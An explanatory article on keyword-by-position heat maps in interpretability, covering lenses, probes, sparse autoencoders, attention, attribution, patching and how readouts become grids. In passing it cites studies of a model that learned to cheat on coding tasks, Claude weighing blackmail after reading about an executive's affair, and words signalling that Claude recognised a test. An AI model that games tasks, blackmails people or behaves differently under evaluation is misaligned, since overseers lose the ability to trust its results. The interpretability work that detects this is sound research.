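# Heat maps of keywords by token position in interpretability research

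## What is a keyword-by-position heat map?

A keyword-by-position heat map is a grid of coloured cells that appears in interpretability research, the study of how AI models work internally. Each row stands for a keyword, a word or concept that the researcher has chosen to track. Each column stands for a position, a place in a text. The colour of a cell gives the result of a measurement that links that keyword to a language model's internal state at that place. Take the sentence "Water froze on the lake" and three keywords that do not occur in it. With invented numbers, the grid might look like this:

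| Keyword | 1: Water | 2: froze | 3: on | 4: the | 5: lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ice | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| winter | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| fish | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.35 |

A printed figure would show a colour in place of each number. If brighter colours stand for higher numbers, the brightest cell is "ice" at position 2. It shows that "ice" scored 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1 after the model had processed "Water froze". This score does not mean that the model was about to write "ice", or that anything to do with ice affected the next word it produced.

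### From a text to word scores

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols treated as single units. The fixed list of all its tokens is its vocabulary, and the model assigns each token in this list a probability of coming next in the text. A token's position is its place in the text, counted from the start. Tokens that the model produces also have positions, so the columns of a heat map can cover both a user's question and the model's answer.

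A keyword is not always a single token. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) examined Claude, Anthropic's language model, as it processed emails that revealed an executive's affair. One of the words their method found was "black", which they print as "black[mail]" because the method scores only single tokens. A row labelled "blackmail" might therefore hold the scores of "black", a token that also names a colour.

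Most current language models are transformers, a design that *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains step by step. The model first replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block gathers information from the vectors at other positions and adds the result to the vector. A feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time, then adds its own output. Researchers call this running total the residual stream because the layers add to the vector rather than replace it. Each position has its own vector, which changes from layer to layer.

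After the last layer, the model converts the vector into word scores, one for each token in the vocabulary, using a fixed table of numbers called the unembedding matrix. To score a token, the model multiplies each number in the vector by the matching number in the token's table entry and adds up the products. For example, if the vector were just (2, −1), a token with the entry (1, 0) would score 2, and one with the entry (0, 1) would score −1. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If these two tokens were the whole vocabulary, their probabilities would be about 95% and 5%.

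The model uses this conversion only after its last layer, but interpretability researchers also apply it, or a modified form of it, to the residual stream at earlier layers. Converting an internal vector into word scores in this way is called a readout. In a model with 40 layers, readouts at every layer for three keywords and five positions give 600 scores, and the researcher has to decide how to reduce them to the grid's fifteen cells.

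These studies mostly examine models in which information travels only from left to right. Attention at position 5 can draw only on positions 1 to 5, so the state at any position depends only on the token there and the tokens before it. In the invented grid, changing the last token, at position 5, from "lake" to "road" would therefore leave the first four columns unchanged, including the low score for "fish" at position 2.

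Gurnee and colleagues tested whether a question affects what a readout picks up while the model processes a passage. They had to put the question first, because a question placed after the passage could not have changed the columns over it. When they asked which part of speech would come next, words such as "adjective" appeared in the readout at three positions in the passage. When they asked only for the next word, these labels appeared nowhere, although the model correctly supplied an adjective.

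The same study contains a keyword-by-position heat map in the strict sense. The model processed lists of 80 words in four blocks of 20, each block from a single category, such as animals. Each row is a listed word, and each column is a comma between words. Each cell gives the probability that the row's word was among the 25 highest-scoring tokens in the vocabulary at that comma. The scores came from the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a readout that estimates which words an internal vector tends to make the model produce, now or later, on average over many texts. Each category's words entered the top 25 at the start of their block, stayed there until it ended, and dropped out within a few words of the next category.

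### Shaded tables before language models

People have shaded tables for more than a century. *The History of the Cluster Heat Map* (Wilkinson and Friendly, 2009) begins with Toussaint Loua, who in 1873 summarised 40 maps of Paris in one table of social statistics for its 20 districts. He coloured it by hand, from white for low values through yellow and blue to red for high ones. Flinders Petrie wanted to put ancient artefacts in order of age, so in 1899 he rearranged the rows and columns of a table of their attributes to bring the largest values near the diagonal. In 1909 Jan Czekanowski combined shading with sorting, and in 1973 Robert Ling wrote a program that produced greys by printing characters on top of one another. Biologists then widely used heat maps to display gene activity.

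Petrie's method applies only to the rows of a keyword-by-position heat map, because the columns must follow the order of the text. The researcher can put the rows in any order, and placing related keywords next to each other makes their bright cells form a solid block instead of scattered spots.

### Figures that look similar

Several other figures in interpretability papers use the same squares and colours for different quantities.

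| Figure | Rows | Columns | What the shade measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword-by-position heat map | Chosen words | Positions | Link between a chosen word and the state at a position |
| Attention matrix | Tokens | Tokens | How heavily one position draws on another |
| Grid of decoded words | Layers | Positions | Usually the probability of the word printed in the cell |
| Grid of intervention effects | Layers | Positions | Change in the output after a researcher alters the state there |
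| Shaded text | Lines of running text | None | One value for each token |

Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, reproduce a well-known attention matrix from Bahdanau and colleagues' work on machine translation. The columns are the words of an English sentence, and the rows are the words of its French translation. Shades of grey show which English words the system drew on for each French word, and the pattern reflects the different order of noun and adjective in "European Economic Area". Every label in this matrix is a word from one of the two sentences, whereas a keyword in a keyword-by-position heat map need not occur in the text.

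A token covariance map is another square grid that is easy to mistake for an attention matrix. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) plots how much the model's internal vectors at each pair of positions vary together. The resulting map is symmetric, whereas half of the attention matrix in a left-to-right model is empty because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions.

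The grid of decoded words looks most like a keyword heat map, because it also shows words above positions. *InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that draws this kind of grid. For each layer and position, the tool prints the most likely word in a cell and shades the cell by that word's probability. Nobody chooses the words in advance, which helps prevent researchers from picking the words they hope to find, but a word in second place does not appear as the cell's label even if its score is almost as high. A keyword grid can show a word ranked second or twentieth, but it leaves out every word that the researcher did not think of.

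Gurnee and colleagues also use a figure that lies between the two, showing the rank of one chosen word at every layer and position. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and tracked the numbers 21, 42 and 49 at the last position. The first intermediate result, 21, reached the top of the readout before the others. The second, 42, reached it about 8% of the model's depth later, and the answer, 49, reached it only in the final layers. A keyword-by-position heat map that takes the best rank over all layers would show three bright cells in one column, but not the order in which they appeared.

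In a grid of intervention effects, a high value means that changing the model's internal state at that layer and position altered the output, which no readout can establish by itself. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran such interventions in *When Does the Concept of "Dog" Emerge in an Audio LLM?*, using a model that answers questions about sound recordings. They identified the direction in the model's vectors that corresponds to the word "dog", removed or added it at one layer and one position at a time, and compared the change in the answer scores with the change from control directions. Four layers and four positions make a grid of sixteen cells, although the paper reports the results in text and tables. At the last position before the answer, in layers 22 and 24, six of eight comparisons met the paper's criteria for an effect. At the other positions, at most two did.

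Shaded text is often a single row of a keyword grid, wrapped over several lines. Gurnee and colleagues shade each token of a passage where a label such as "adjective" is among the ten highest-scoring words, using darker shades for better ranks. In another figure they shade every token where any two-digit number or number word is in the top three, so one row covers many keywords. Other researchers shade text by attribution, a score for how much each input word contributed to the output. The result can look identical to a keyword readout, but a dark shade on "froze" then shows how much that word influenced the answer, rather than the model's state at that word.

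### A measurement that looks like a train of thought

Readers can easily see a row of words that brighten one after another above a sentence as a record of somebody thinking, and public accounts of the J-lens have encouraged this. Anthropic's summary of the research describes what Claude can do once "France" has "lit up" inside it, and Ojha, in *Mind the J-Space*, introduces the findings as Claude's "inner monologue". Hugging Face's explanatory article *J-Space* is more careful. It asks what finding a thought in a language model would mean, and it denies that the results settle whether Claude has experiences.

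The lists of words show how such a reading can go wrong. In the blocked lists, a bright block of 20 animals could be misread as showing that the model holds all 20 in memory. When Gurnee and colleagues used lists from a single category, nearly all 80 words were in the readout after the first few items, including words that the model had not yet reached and so could not have been recalling from the list. They conclude that the internal state represents the category, and that the individual words score highly because they belong to it.

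Bright cells in a logit-lens heat map may also be little more than a sequence of guesses about the next word. The logit lens applies the model's final word-scoring step to an earlier layer, and *Contrastive Projection*, a 2026 paper, finds that this readout mostly reflects the model's prediction of the next token. The J-lens reaches beyond the next token, but its average over many texts makes it less specific to the text being read. According to *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, a 2026 mathematical analysis of the J-lens, the top words describe what a state disposes the model to say across contexts, not what the model says in the present one.

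Researchers can also read too much into these grids. Brunello and colleagues asked a model to reverse the number 13843234, and it answered 43234381, with the 8 and one of the 3s in the wrong order. Their grid showed the correct 8 in the output of a feed-forward block four layers from the end. Based on this and a diagram of the information flow, they suggested that the model had made the right computation and then forgotten its task. When they inserted an 8 into the internal state, the two digits came out in the right order, but the model added an extra 3 at the end. This shows that the inserted digit affected the answer, but it gives little support to the idea that the model forgot its task. A signal for 8 that was too weak to determine the output would explain the error just as well.

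A readout may correctly show what information is present in a model even when the model is not using it. Belinkov and Glass made this point years before the J-lens, using a translation system. A separate classifier could identify a sentence's tense from the system's internal vectors about 90% of the time, but only 79% of the translations had the correct tense. Gurnee and colleagues found a clearer example by giving Claude Spanish passages with four kinds of task: name the language, answer a question that depends on it (such as naming an author who wrote in it), continue the passage, or say whether the language changes partway through. The word "Spanish" appeared in the readouts at similar rates in all four. When the team swapped the internal directions for "Spanish" and "French", the model named French as the language and Victor Hugo as the author, but it still continued the passage in fluent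 Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted it. A heat map row for "Spanish" could therefore look much the same in all four tasks, even though the swap changed the answers in only two.

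## What do the numbers in the cells measure?

In the experiment with Spanish passages, the readout and the swap gave different results on the same tasks because they measure different things. A cell's number can measure the presence of information in the model's state, the model's disposition to say a word, an input token's contribution to an output, or the effect of changing the state. The coloured squares look the same in every case, so a reader has to know the formula to interpret them.

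In the formulas below, h is the residual stream at one position after one layer. The "norm" step rescales h to a standard size, and the unembedding matrix W_U then turns the result into word scores.

### The logit lens

The simplest word readout applies the model's own last step to an earlier layer:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

The researcher runs the model on the text, saves h at the chosen layer and position, rescales it and multiplies it by W_U to get the word scores, called logits. Softmax turns these into probabilities, and the keyword's probability goes into the cell. As Ferrando and colleagues explain, these probabilities are the prediction the model would make if it skipped all the later layers. A high value for "ice" therefore means the model would probably write "ice" next if it stopped at that layer.

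A researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced the method in a 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*, using OpenAI's GPT-2. The method could have failed, because a model could rotate its vectors in every layer without losing information, and the unembedding matrix would then turn the earlier vectors into nonsense. The post suggests two reasons why GPT-2 does not do this. Each layer adds to the vector, which tends to keep the coordinates the same from one layer to the next. A common training penalty on large weights also favors spreading the computation over many small changes.

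The logit lens can supply several numbers for the same cell, such as a word's logit, probability or rank. Suppose the vocabulary has only three words. At position A, the logits are 4 for "ice", 5 for "snow" and 0 for "fish". At position B, they are 3, 1 and 0. The logit for "ice" is higher at A, but its probability rises from 27% at A to 84% at B, and its rank from second to first. A would therefore be the brighter cell in a heat map of logits, but B would be brighter in one of probabilities or ranks. Logits also have no absolute scale, because adding the same amount to every word's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

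The original post shows grids of the same GPT-2 states coloured by the logit of each cell's top word, by the rank of the model's final top word, and by KL divergence from the final prediction. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and equals zero when they are identical. A cell can rank the model's final top word highly even when its own top word is poor, so the grid of ranks shows the model converging on its answer earlier than the top words alone would suggest.

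A low value does not show that the model lacks the information. In a test in the post, two sentences about the meanings of "plasma" both contain the phrase "when people say plasma". Just before the second "plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicted the word, but it stayed far down the ranking until the last few layers. The model must have kept enough information somewhere to copy the word. The readout preserved the word much better at the first "plasma". A dark cell in one column may therefore mean only that the information is still in another column.

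### The tuned lens

The logit lens works less well for some models than for others. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open language model. In two other open models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top word was often just the input token in more than half the layers. The team therefore added a trained correction:

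tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(A h + b))

Each layer has its own matrix A and constant vector b. The researchers run the model on ordinary text and adjust A and b to minimize the KL divergence between the readout at that layer and the model's final prediction at the same position. The model itself does not change. A high value for "ice" means that states like this one usually lead the model to predict "ice" as the next token.

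### The Jacobian lens

The J-lens also inserts a matrix before the word-scoring step, but nobody trains it to match the output:

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

J is an average of Jacobians. A Jacobian is a table of rates that gives, for a tiny change in each number of one vector, the resulting change in each number of another. Gurnee and colleagues compute J for each layer as follows:

1. Run the model on a text of 128 tokens.
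2. Pick a source position and calculate how a tiny change in its vector at this layer would change the final vector at the same position and at every later one.
3. Average these Jacobians over source and later positions.
4. Repeat for 1,000 texts and average again.

Suppose, for example, that h is (1, 3), that the unembedding entry for "ice" is (1, 0), and that the entry for "lake" is (0, 1). Without the norm step, the logit lens scores "ice" at 1 and "lake" at 3. If the later layers on average swap the two numbers, the matrix J turns h into (3, 1). The J-lens then scores "ice" at 3 and "lake" at 1, which reverses the ranking.

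A high J-lens value for "ice" means that, on average over many texts, a state like this makes the model more likely to say "ice", either as the next word or later. For example, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", "orange" was the top word across a range of layers. In the final layers, the top entry was "edly", the rest of the word Claude was copying.

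### Why the J-lens averages over many texts

A Jacobian from a single text mixes the model's general tendency to output a concept's word with the way the concept is used in that text. If the text asks how many legs a web-spinning animal has, strengthening the concept "spider" might raise the score of "eight". In most other texts, it would raise the score of "spider" without affecting "eight". Averaging across many texts keeps the effect that recurs and weakens the one specific to the question.

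Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, describe exactly what survives. For any direction v in the model's vectors, the strength of its average effect is a product of three numbers:

size of J v = a × ρ_τ × ρ_c

The number a is the average size of the effect. The other two numbers are shares between 0 and 1. ρ_τ is the share of the effect that remains after averaging over later positions, and ρ_c is the share that remains after averaging over texts. If a direction shifts the final vector by 2 units the same way everywhere, the average effect is 2. If the shift goes one way in half the texts and the opposite way in the rest, the average effect is zero, although the vector still shifts by 2 units in each text.

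A J-lens cell can therefore be dark even when its concept matters a great deal, because the concept's effects differ between contexts. Ostrow and colleagues give two examples: a document's overall topic has a steady effect across positions, while the effect of word type changes quickly. A row for a topic may therefore light up more easily than a row for a grammatical category, even when the state contains both. They also warn that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians it averages, and illustrate this with four open models.

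*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* reports that a small fraction of position pairs accounts for most of the total sensitivity, so these pairs dominate the average. Some of them lie close together, especially in later layers, where the readout mostly concerns the next few tokens. Others involve a few positions that influence many later ones or draw on many earlier ones. Using only the 10% to 20% of positions with the greatest sensitivity improved the recovery of correct intermediate concepts.

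Researchers disagree about whether J also predicts the model's later states. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* treats J as an approximation to the best linear prediction of those states. J equals that prediction if the internal vectors follow a normal distribution, and the paper measures larger errors in early layers. Ostrow and colleagues object that real vectors are far from normally distributed, because a few of their entries are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The J-lens is a poor predictor of the next token. Gurnee and colleagues found that it did worse than even the logit lens through most of the network.

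### Why the tuned lens tends to skip ahead

Gurnee and colleagues accept that result because they want to see the steps before an answer. In one of their prompts, the answer "red" depended on the unstated step "Mars". The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but fragments of words in the lower ones. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards, with "Mars" only at lower ranks.

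The difference arises because the tuned lens is trained to match the model's final prediction. This training rewards it for using any early clue to the answer, even if the model has not yet computed the answer. If questions about a planet's colour usually end in "red", the tuned lens can give "red" a higher score based only on signs of such a question. In the first third of Claude's layers, almost all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the constant b, which doesn't depend on the text.

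The team also compared the lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate words. The J-lens recovered these words best in all six, although its lead over the logit lens was modest in two. The tuned lens recovered almost none of them in two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break. The team had invented the J-lens and chose prompts with unspoken steps, which suit its purpose. Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to follow the model's developing prediction, and by that measure it was the best of the three.

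Hugging Face's article shows how much the choice of lens can matter in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21, and a form of the word was at the top from layers 22 to 24. With the logit lens, "spider" appeared among the top eight words only after layer 26. At layer 23, a heat map's cell for this concept would therefore be bright with the J-lens but dark with the logit lens.

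### Scoring one chosen word

A heat map with only a few keywords does not need a ranking of the whole vocabulary. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives the J-lens score of a single word w as an inner product, the same multiply-and-add step that produces the model's own word scores:

score(w) = d(w) · h

The word's direction, d(w), is a vector that combines the word's entry in the unembedding matrix, the learned constants in the norm step, and J. A high score means that the state extends far in this direction, which favours the word.

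This score leaves out the part of the norm step that divides all the word scores at a position by the same number. Omitting it doesn't change how the words rank at that position, but it does affect comparisons between columns. If the vector at one position points the same way as the vector at another but is twice as long, all its inner products are twice as large. Cosine similarity avoids this by dividing the inner product by the lengths of both vectors, so it measures only how closely their directions agree.

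Gurnee and colleagues sometimes use a third kind of score. They approximate h as closely as they can with a weighted sum of a few word directions, usually no more than 25, and allow no negative weights. Each cell shows the weight on a word's direction in that sum. If "ice" already accounts for most of what "frozen" would add, "frozen" may receive zero despite having a high inner product with h. A dark row in this kind of grid may therefore just mean that a similar word received the weight instead.

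### Probes

Vocabulary readouts cannot directly score a property such as "the sentence is positive", which may have no suitable token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to detect such a property:

probe(h) = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. To train a sentiment probe, a researcher collects positive and negative sentences, records the model's vectors for them, and adjusts w and b until the formula separates the two groups. The researcher then tests the probe on held-out sentences and applies it at each position of a new text. A high value means that the vector at that position resembles the vectors from sentences labelled positive.

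The row label comes from the researcher's examples, and it can be wrong even when the probe is accurate. If all the positive sentences are film reviews and all the negative ones are complaints about deliveries, a row labelled "positive sentiment" may track films instead. Researchers can reduce this risk by matching the examples on everything except the property of interest.

Probes are also trained differently from the tuned lens. Belrose and colleagues train their lens to match the model's own predictions, so the training does not reward it for learning information that the model has not learned. A probe is trained on human labels and may learn to work out the answer from other information in the vector. Ferrando and colleagues describe a check in which researchers train the same probe on randomised labels. If it does nearly as well on these, its accuracy is weak evidence about the model.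 Even a probe that passes this check shows only that the information is present, as the translation system's errors with tense illustrated.

### Sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder does not require the researcher to choose a concept first. It is a small separate network that learns to rebuild the model's vectors from a large dictionary of patterns, called features, using only a few at a time. Ferrando and colleagues give the activation of its features as:

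features(h) = ReLU((h − b_dec) W_enc + b_enc)

W_enc is a learned matrix, and the two b terms are learned constants. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. A second matrix then rebuilds h from the nonzero features. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total feature activation, and this penalty pushes most features to zero. A high value means the reconstruction of h uses a large amount of one learned pattern.

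Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the words it promotes, or by asking a language model to describe what those texts have in common. A row labelled "winter" might belong to a feature that also responds to skiing or white objects. Ferrando and colleagues cite a warning that strong and weak activations of the same unit can suggest different meanings. A label based only on the strongest examples may therefore be wrong for the moderately bright cells in a heat map.

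The penalty makes activations smaller than an accurate reconstruction would require, a problem known as shrinkage. The reconstruction also leaves part of the state unexplained. In one study that Ferrando and colleagues discuss, the errors amounted to 1% to 15% of the variance. A concept missing from every row could be in the unexplained part.

### Attention weights

The measurements so far describe a state. Attention weights describe how information moves between positions. Each attention block contains several separate units called heads. For a head at position i, the weight on position j is:

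weight(i, j) = softmax over j of (q_i · k_j / √d)

The head computes a query vector from the state at position i and a key vector from the state at each available position. It takes the inner product of the query with each key, divides by the square root of the vectors' dimension, and applies softmax so that the weights add up to one. A high weight for position j means that the head drew heavily on that position when it updated position i.

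An attention weight doesn't reflect the length of the vector it multiplies. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 1 contributes a vector of length 0.9, but a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes one of length 2. Some researchers therefore plot the length of the weighted vector instead. A single head's grid also omits every other head and the feed-forward blocks, which is partly why researchers dispute whether attention weights explain a model's output.

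### Gradient attribution

Gradient attribution connects the input directly to an output word. In the simplest version, the researcher chooses a word, calculates how a tiny change in each input token's vector would change that word's logit, and takes the length of the resulting list of rates. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, write this as:

influence(t) = ‖vᵀ J_t‖

J_t is the Jacobian of the model's final vector with respect to the input vector at position t, and v selects the part of the output to explain. Semantic Scope sets v to the unembedding vector of a chosen word, so the score is the length of the gradient of that word's logit with respect to the input vector. A high score means that a small change to that input vector could change the logit by a relatively large amount. Using one row for each output word gives a keyword-by-position heat map.

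Semantic Scope computes its Jacobian, J_t, from the one text under study, whereas the J-lens uses a Jacobian averaged over other texts. The columns also mean different things. A bright J-lens cell for "ice" at "froze" means that the state at "froze" disposes the model to say "ice", while a bright Semantic Scope cell at the same place means that the final score for "ice" is sensitive to the input token "froze".

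Liu and colleagues applied Semantic Scope to LLaMA-3.2 1B, using instructions written like a system prompt. The score for "truthful" depended most on the input word "deceive", and the score for "nice" on "argue". The influence is a length, so it is never negative and cannot show whether "deceive" raised or lowered the score for "truthful".

Two other versions use a different v. Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a change most affects the next-word probabilities as a whole, which suits translation, where several words may be correct. Temperature Scope uses the direction of the final vector and measures influence on the model's confidence. Neither version's grid measures influence on a particular keyword, even if the researcher prints one beside it.

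Liu and colleagues tested the scores by replacing the 5%, 10% and 20% most influential input tokens with zeros and measuring the fall in the correct word's log-probability. On one set of passages with LLaMA-3.2 3B, the result was −1.16 for Semantic Scope, −1.12 for gradient × input (an older method that multiplies each gradient by the input itself) and −0.23 for random choice. A more negative number means a larger fall. On the two Qwen models, Semantic Scope did worse than integrated gradients, another older method, on both datasets, although Liu and colleagues state that their methods consistently outperform it.

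A gradient measures only the effect of a tiny change. If the output rises steeply as a word's signal grows from 0 to 1 and then levels off, the gradient at a signal of 3 is close to zero, even though removing the word would change the output a lot. Integrated gradients address this by averaging the gradient along a path from an empty or neutral input to the real one. The result then depends on which starting input is chosen, and Liu and colleagues argue that the artificial inputs along the path distort the results for language models.

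### Patching

Patching replaces an internal vector with another one and measures the change in the output:

effect = difference between output(x) and output(x with h replaced by h′)

Ferrando and colleagues illustrate activation patching with the texts "Paris is in" and "Rome is in". The researcher runs the model on the Paris text and saves the output of one feed-forward block, then runs the Rome text and inserts the saved vector at the same layer and position. The later layers run as usual, and the prediction changes from "Italy" to "France". A high value in a cell means that this particular replacement, at that layer and position, changed the output substantially.

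Replacing a whole vector changes everything it contains, so a map with keywords as rows needs a narrower intervention. If u is a keyword's direction with length 1, the researcher can replace only the amount of h along u:

new h = h − (h · u)u + (h′ · u)u

With h = (3, 1), h′ = (−2, 5) and u = (1, 0), the new vector is (−2, 1), with the first number from h′ and the second from h. Gurnee and colleagues used a related method to swap "Spanish" and "French". They measured how much of each word's direction the state contained, exchanged the two amounts, and left the rest of the state unchanged.

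The size of an effect depends on what replaces the original vector. Researchers use a vector from another text, an average over many texts, a vector of zeros, or a vector from a run with added noise. Zeros and noise can put the model into states it would never reach by itself, so a large effect may show only that the intervention disrupted the model.

The number in a cell also depends on how change is measured. KL divergence reflects any change in the next-word probabilities, including changes unrelated to the keyword. The difference between the logits of "Italy" and "France" reflects only a shift between those two words, but it also shows the direction of the shift.

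### What each value supports

| Value in the cell | Kind of evidence | Question answered | Claim not supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Disposition to say a word | Would the model say this word next if it stopped at this layer? | The later layers use this word |
| Tuned lens | Disposition to say a word | Do states like this usually end in this word as the next token? | The model has already worked out the answer |
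| J-lens | Disposition to say a word | Does a state like this tend, across texts, to make the model say this word now or later? | The word will come next or affects the answer here |
| Linear probe | Presence | Does this state resemble the examples with this label? | The model uses the labelled property |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | Presence | How much of this learned pattern does the reconstruction use? | The pattern means exactly what its label says |
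| Attention weight | Contribution to one head's update | How heavily did this head draw on this position? | This token determined the output |
| Gradient attribution | Estimated contribution to an output | How sensitive is the output to a tiny change in this token? | Removing the token would have an effect of this size |
| Patching | Causal effect | How much did this replacement change the output? | The state normally has this effect in other texts |

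## How do model activations become a coloured grid?

A readout over 25 layers of a 200-token text, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, produces 500 million scores, but a heat map of ten keywords over the same text has only 2,000 cells. Two researchers who start with the same scores can produce grids that appear to contradict each other if they discard different scores or merge the rest differently.

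### Choosing the words

A model's vocabulary may contain separate tokens for "ice", "Ice" and "ice" with a space before it, and more for the same word in other languages. One state can favour several of these tokens at once. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a sparse-autoencoder feature for numerical limits whose top words included "limits", "Limit", "limit" and "lím", the start of the Spanish word. A row for "limit" alone would show only part of that signal.

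Researchers can pool the variants into one row by adding their probabilities or taking the best rank among them. If the three versions of "ice" have probabilities of 0.04, 0.03 and 0.05, the pooled row shows 0.12. With more variants, the row can light up in more cells. Gurnee and colleagues compiled 28 tokens that suggest Claude has recognised a test, including "fake", "mock", "Mock" and the fragments "hypoth" and "simul". They used the list for an intervention. A heat map row built from it would be at least as bright in every cell as a row for "fake" alone. It would also respond to "bench", which is presumably listed as the start of "benchmark" but can also mean a seat.

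Long words such as "blackmail" cause a different problem, because the readout can score only their pieces. For a question whose unstated step was "photosynthesis", the closest the J-lens came was "phot". Gurnee and colleagues tested 126 prompts with unstated steps of one to four tokens. The J-lens placed a sharply smaller share of these steps in its top ten as their token count rose, and averaging the scores of the pieces did not help. A row for "photosynthesis" may therefore be darker than a row for "spider" only because the vocabulary splits "photosynthesis" into pieces.

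The team's remedy, which they call the template lens, gives each whole word its own direction. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that led up to the word and stopped just before it. The team ran the model on these passages, averaged its states at the last position, and calculated:

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

Here μ_w is the average state for the word w, and μ is the average over all the words. Subtracting μ removes what the states have in common. Σ measures how much the numbers in the states vary together, and multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight of directions that vary a lot regardless of the word. The small constant λ keeps the calculation stable. The score in a cell is the inner product of the state with t_w.

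The template lens worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, but it needs a few hundred runs of the model per word. In early layers, it also sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does. The team removed a small set of words from the list because they scored highly in many transcripts unrelated to them, which would have made their rows bright in those transcripts.

### Choosing and labelling the columns

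A heat map can leave out some tokens, as the grid of word lists does by having columns only for the commas. The choice of positions can change how large an effect appears. In a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, Gurnee and colleagues counted how often words such as "fake" and "secretly" entered the J-lens's top ten. The count was higher at an "I" that they had inserted at the start of the reply than on average over the first 20 tokens of the model's own replies. The effect would therefore look stronger in a figure with a single column for "I" than in one that covered the opening of the reply.

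Researchers can also merge several token positions into one column. In an experiment with users who mentioned a bereavement, the same team took the best rank that words such as "grief" reached anywhere in the user's message, and did the same for the reply. This reduces a long conversation to two columns, but a word has more chances to rank well in a longer message.

Words in the text can also take up several columns. Claude's vocabulary splits "crookedly" into "cr", "ook" and "edly". The state at "cr" cannot reflect the rest of the word unless the model has predicted it or it appeared earlier in the text. To draw one column per word, the researcher has to pick one piece of each split word or merge the pieces.

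The most common mistake with columns is to read them one place off. A column's label usually names the token that the model has just read, while the state in that column helps to predict the next one:

| Column label | Text the model has read | Token it predicts next |
|---|---|---|
| Water | Water | froze |
| froze | Water froze | on |
| on | Water froze on | the |
| the | Water froze on the | lake |

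In Brunello and colleagues' grids, each column runs from the input token at the bottom to the prediction at the top. Cells at both ends tend to have high probabilities, because the early layers reflect the current token and the last layers reflect the predicted next token. A keyword that occurs in the text can therefore have high values at two positions. For example, a row for "froze" may be bright at "Water", where the model predicts "froze" as the next token, and again at "froze", where the model has just read it.

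Each column shows the model's state after it has read the token in the column's label. The state that led the model to produce that token is one column to the left. Suppose a model answers a question with "No", and the word "lie" is bright in the column labelled "No". The model calculated that state after it had produced "No" and read it back in, so the bright cell doesn't show that "lie" was in the model's state when it chose its answer. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it, they looked for the choice at the colon before the answer, and found "Soccer" there.

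Some figures label each column with the token the model produced at that position, which shifts every label one place to the left. The last layer's readout can show which convention a figure uses. If the top word in each column usually matches the next column's label, the labels are the model's input tokens.

### Merging the layers

At this stage each keyword still has one value per layer at each position, and the grid has room for only one. Take two invented words, A and B, at the same position in a model with five layers. The numbers are ranks, so lower is better:

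| | Word A | Word B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 900 | 40 |
| Layer 2 | 400 | 35 |
| Layer 3 | 12 | 30 |
| Layer 4 | 300 | 38 |
| Layer 5 | 1,100 | 45 |
| Best rank | 12 | 30 |
| Median rank | 400 | 38 |
| Layers in the top 25 | 1 | 0 |
| Layers in the top 50 | 1 | 5 |

If the researcher colours every cell whose best rank is in the top 25, A is coloured but B is not. By median rank, however, B is far stronger, at 38 compared with 400 for A.

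The best rank shows whether a word ranked well in any layer, while the median shows whether it ranked well through much of the model. A brief intermediate result, such as the 21 in Claude's sum, may disappear from a grid of medians, but A's one good rank may be noise. Gurnee and colleagues warned an automated auditing agent about noise in single layers and told it to give more weight to ideas that appear in several layers or at several nearby positions. By that standard, B is the better-supported word, although it never entered the top 25.

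Their word lists show how much the choice can matter. When the words on a list were unrelated, about six of those Claude had read so far were in the top 25 at a given comma, counting each word's best rank over the middle layers. At layer 79 alone, only one or two were. The team concludes that the model can store different words in different layers. A reader who saw six bright cells in a column could easily assume that one vector contained all six words.

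The grid also depends on which layers are included. Gurnee and colleagues read 25 evenly spaced layers and number them from 0 to 100, so "layer 38" is 38% of the way through the model. They mostly combine layers 38 to 92, because earlier readouts are largely noise and later ones mainly give the next token. In the experiment with citrus fruits, a grid of best ranks over all layers would have highlighted both "orange" and the next token, "edly", at "ook".

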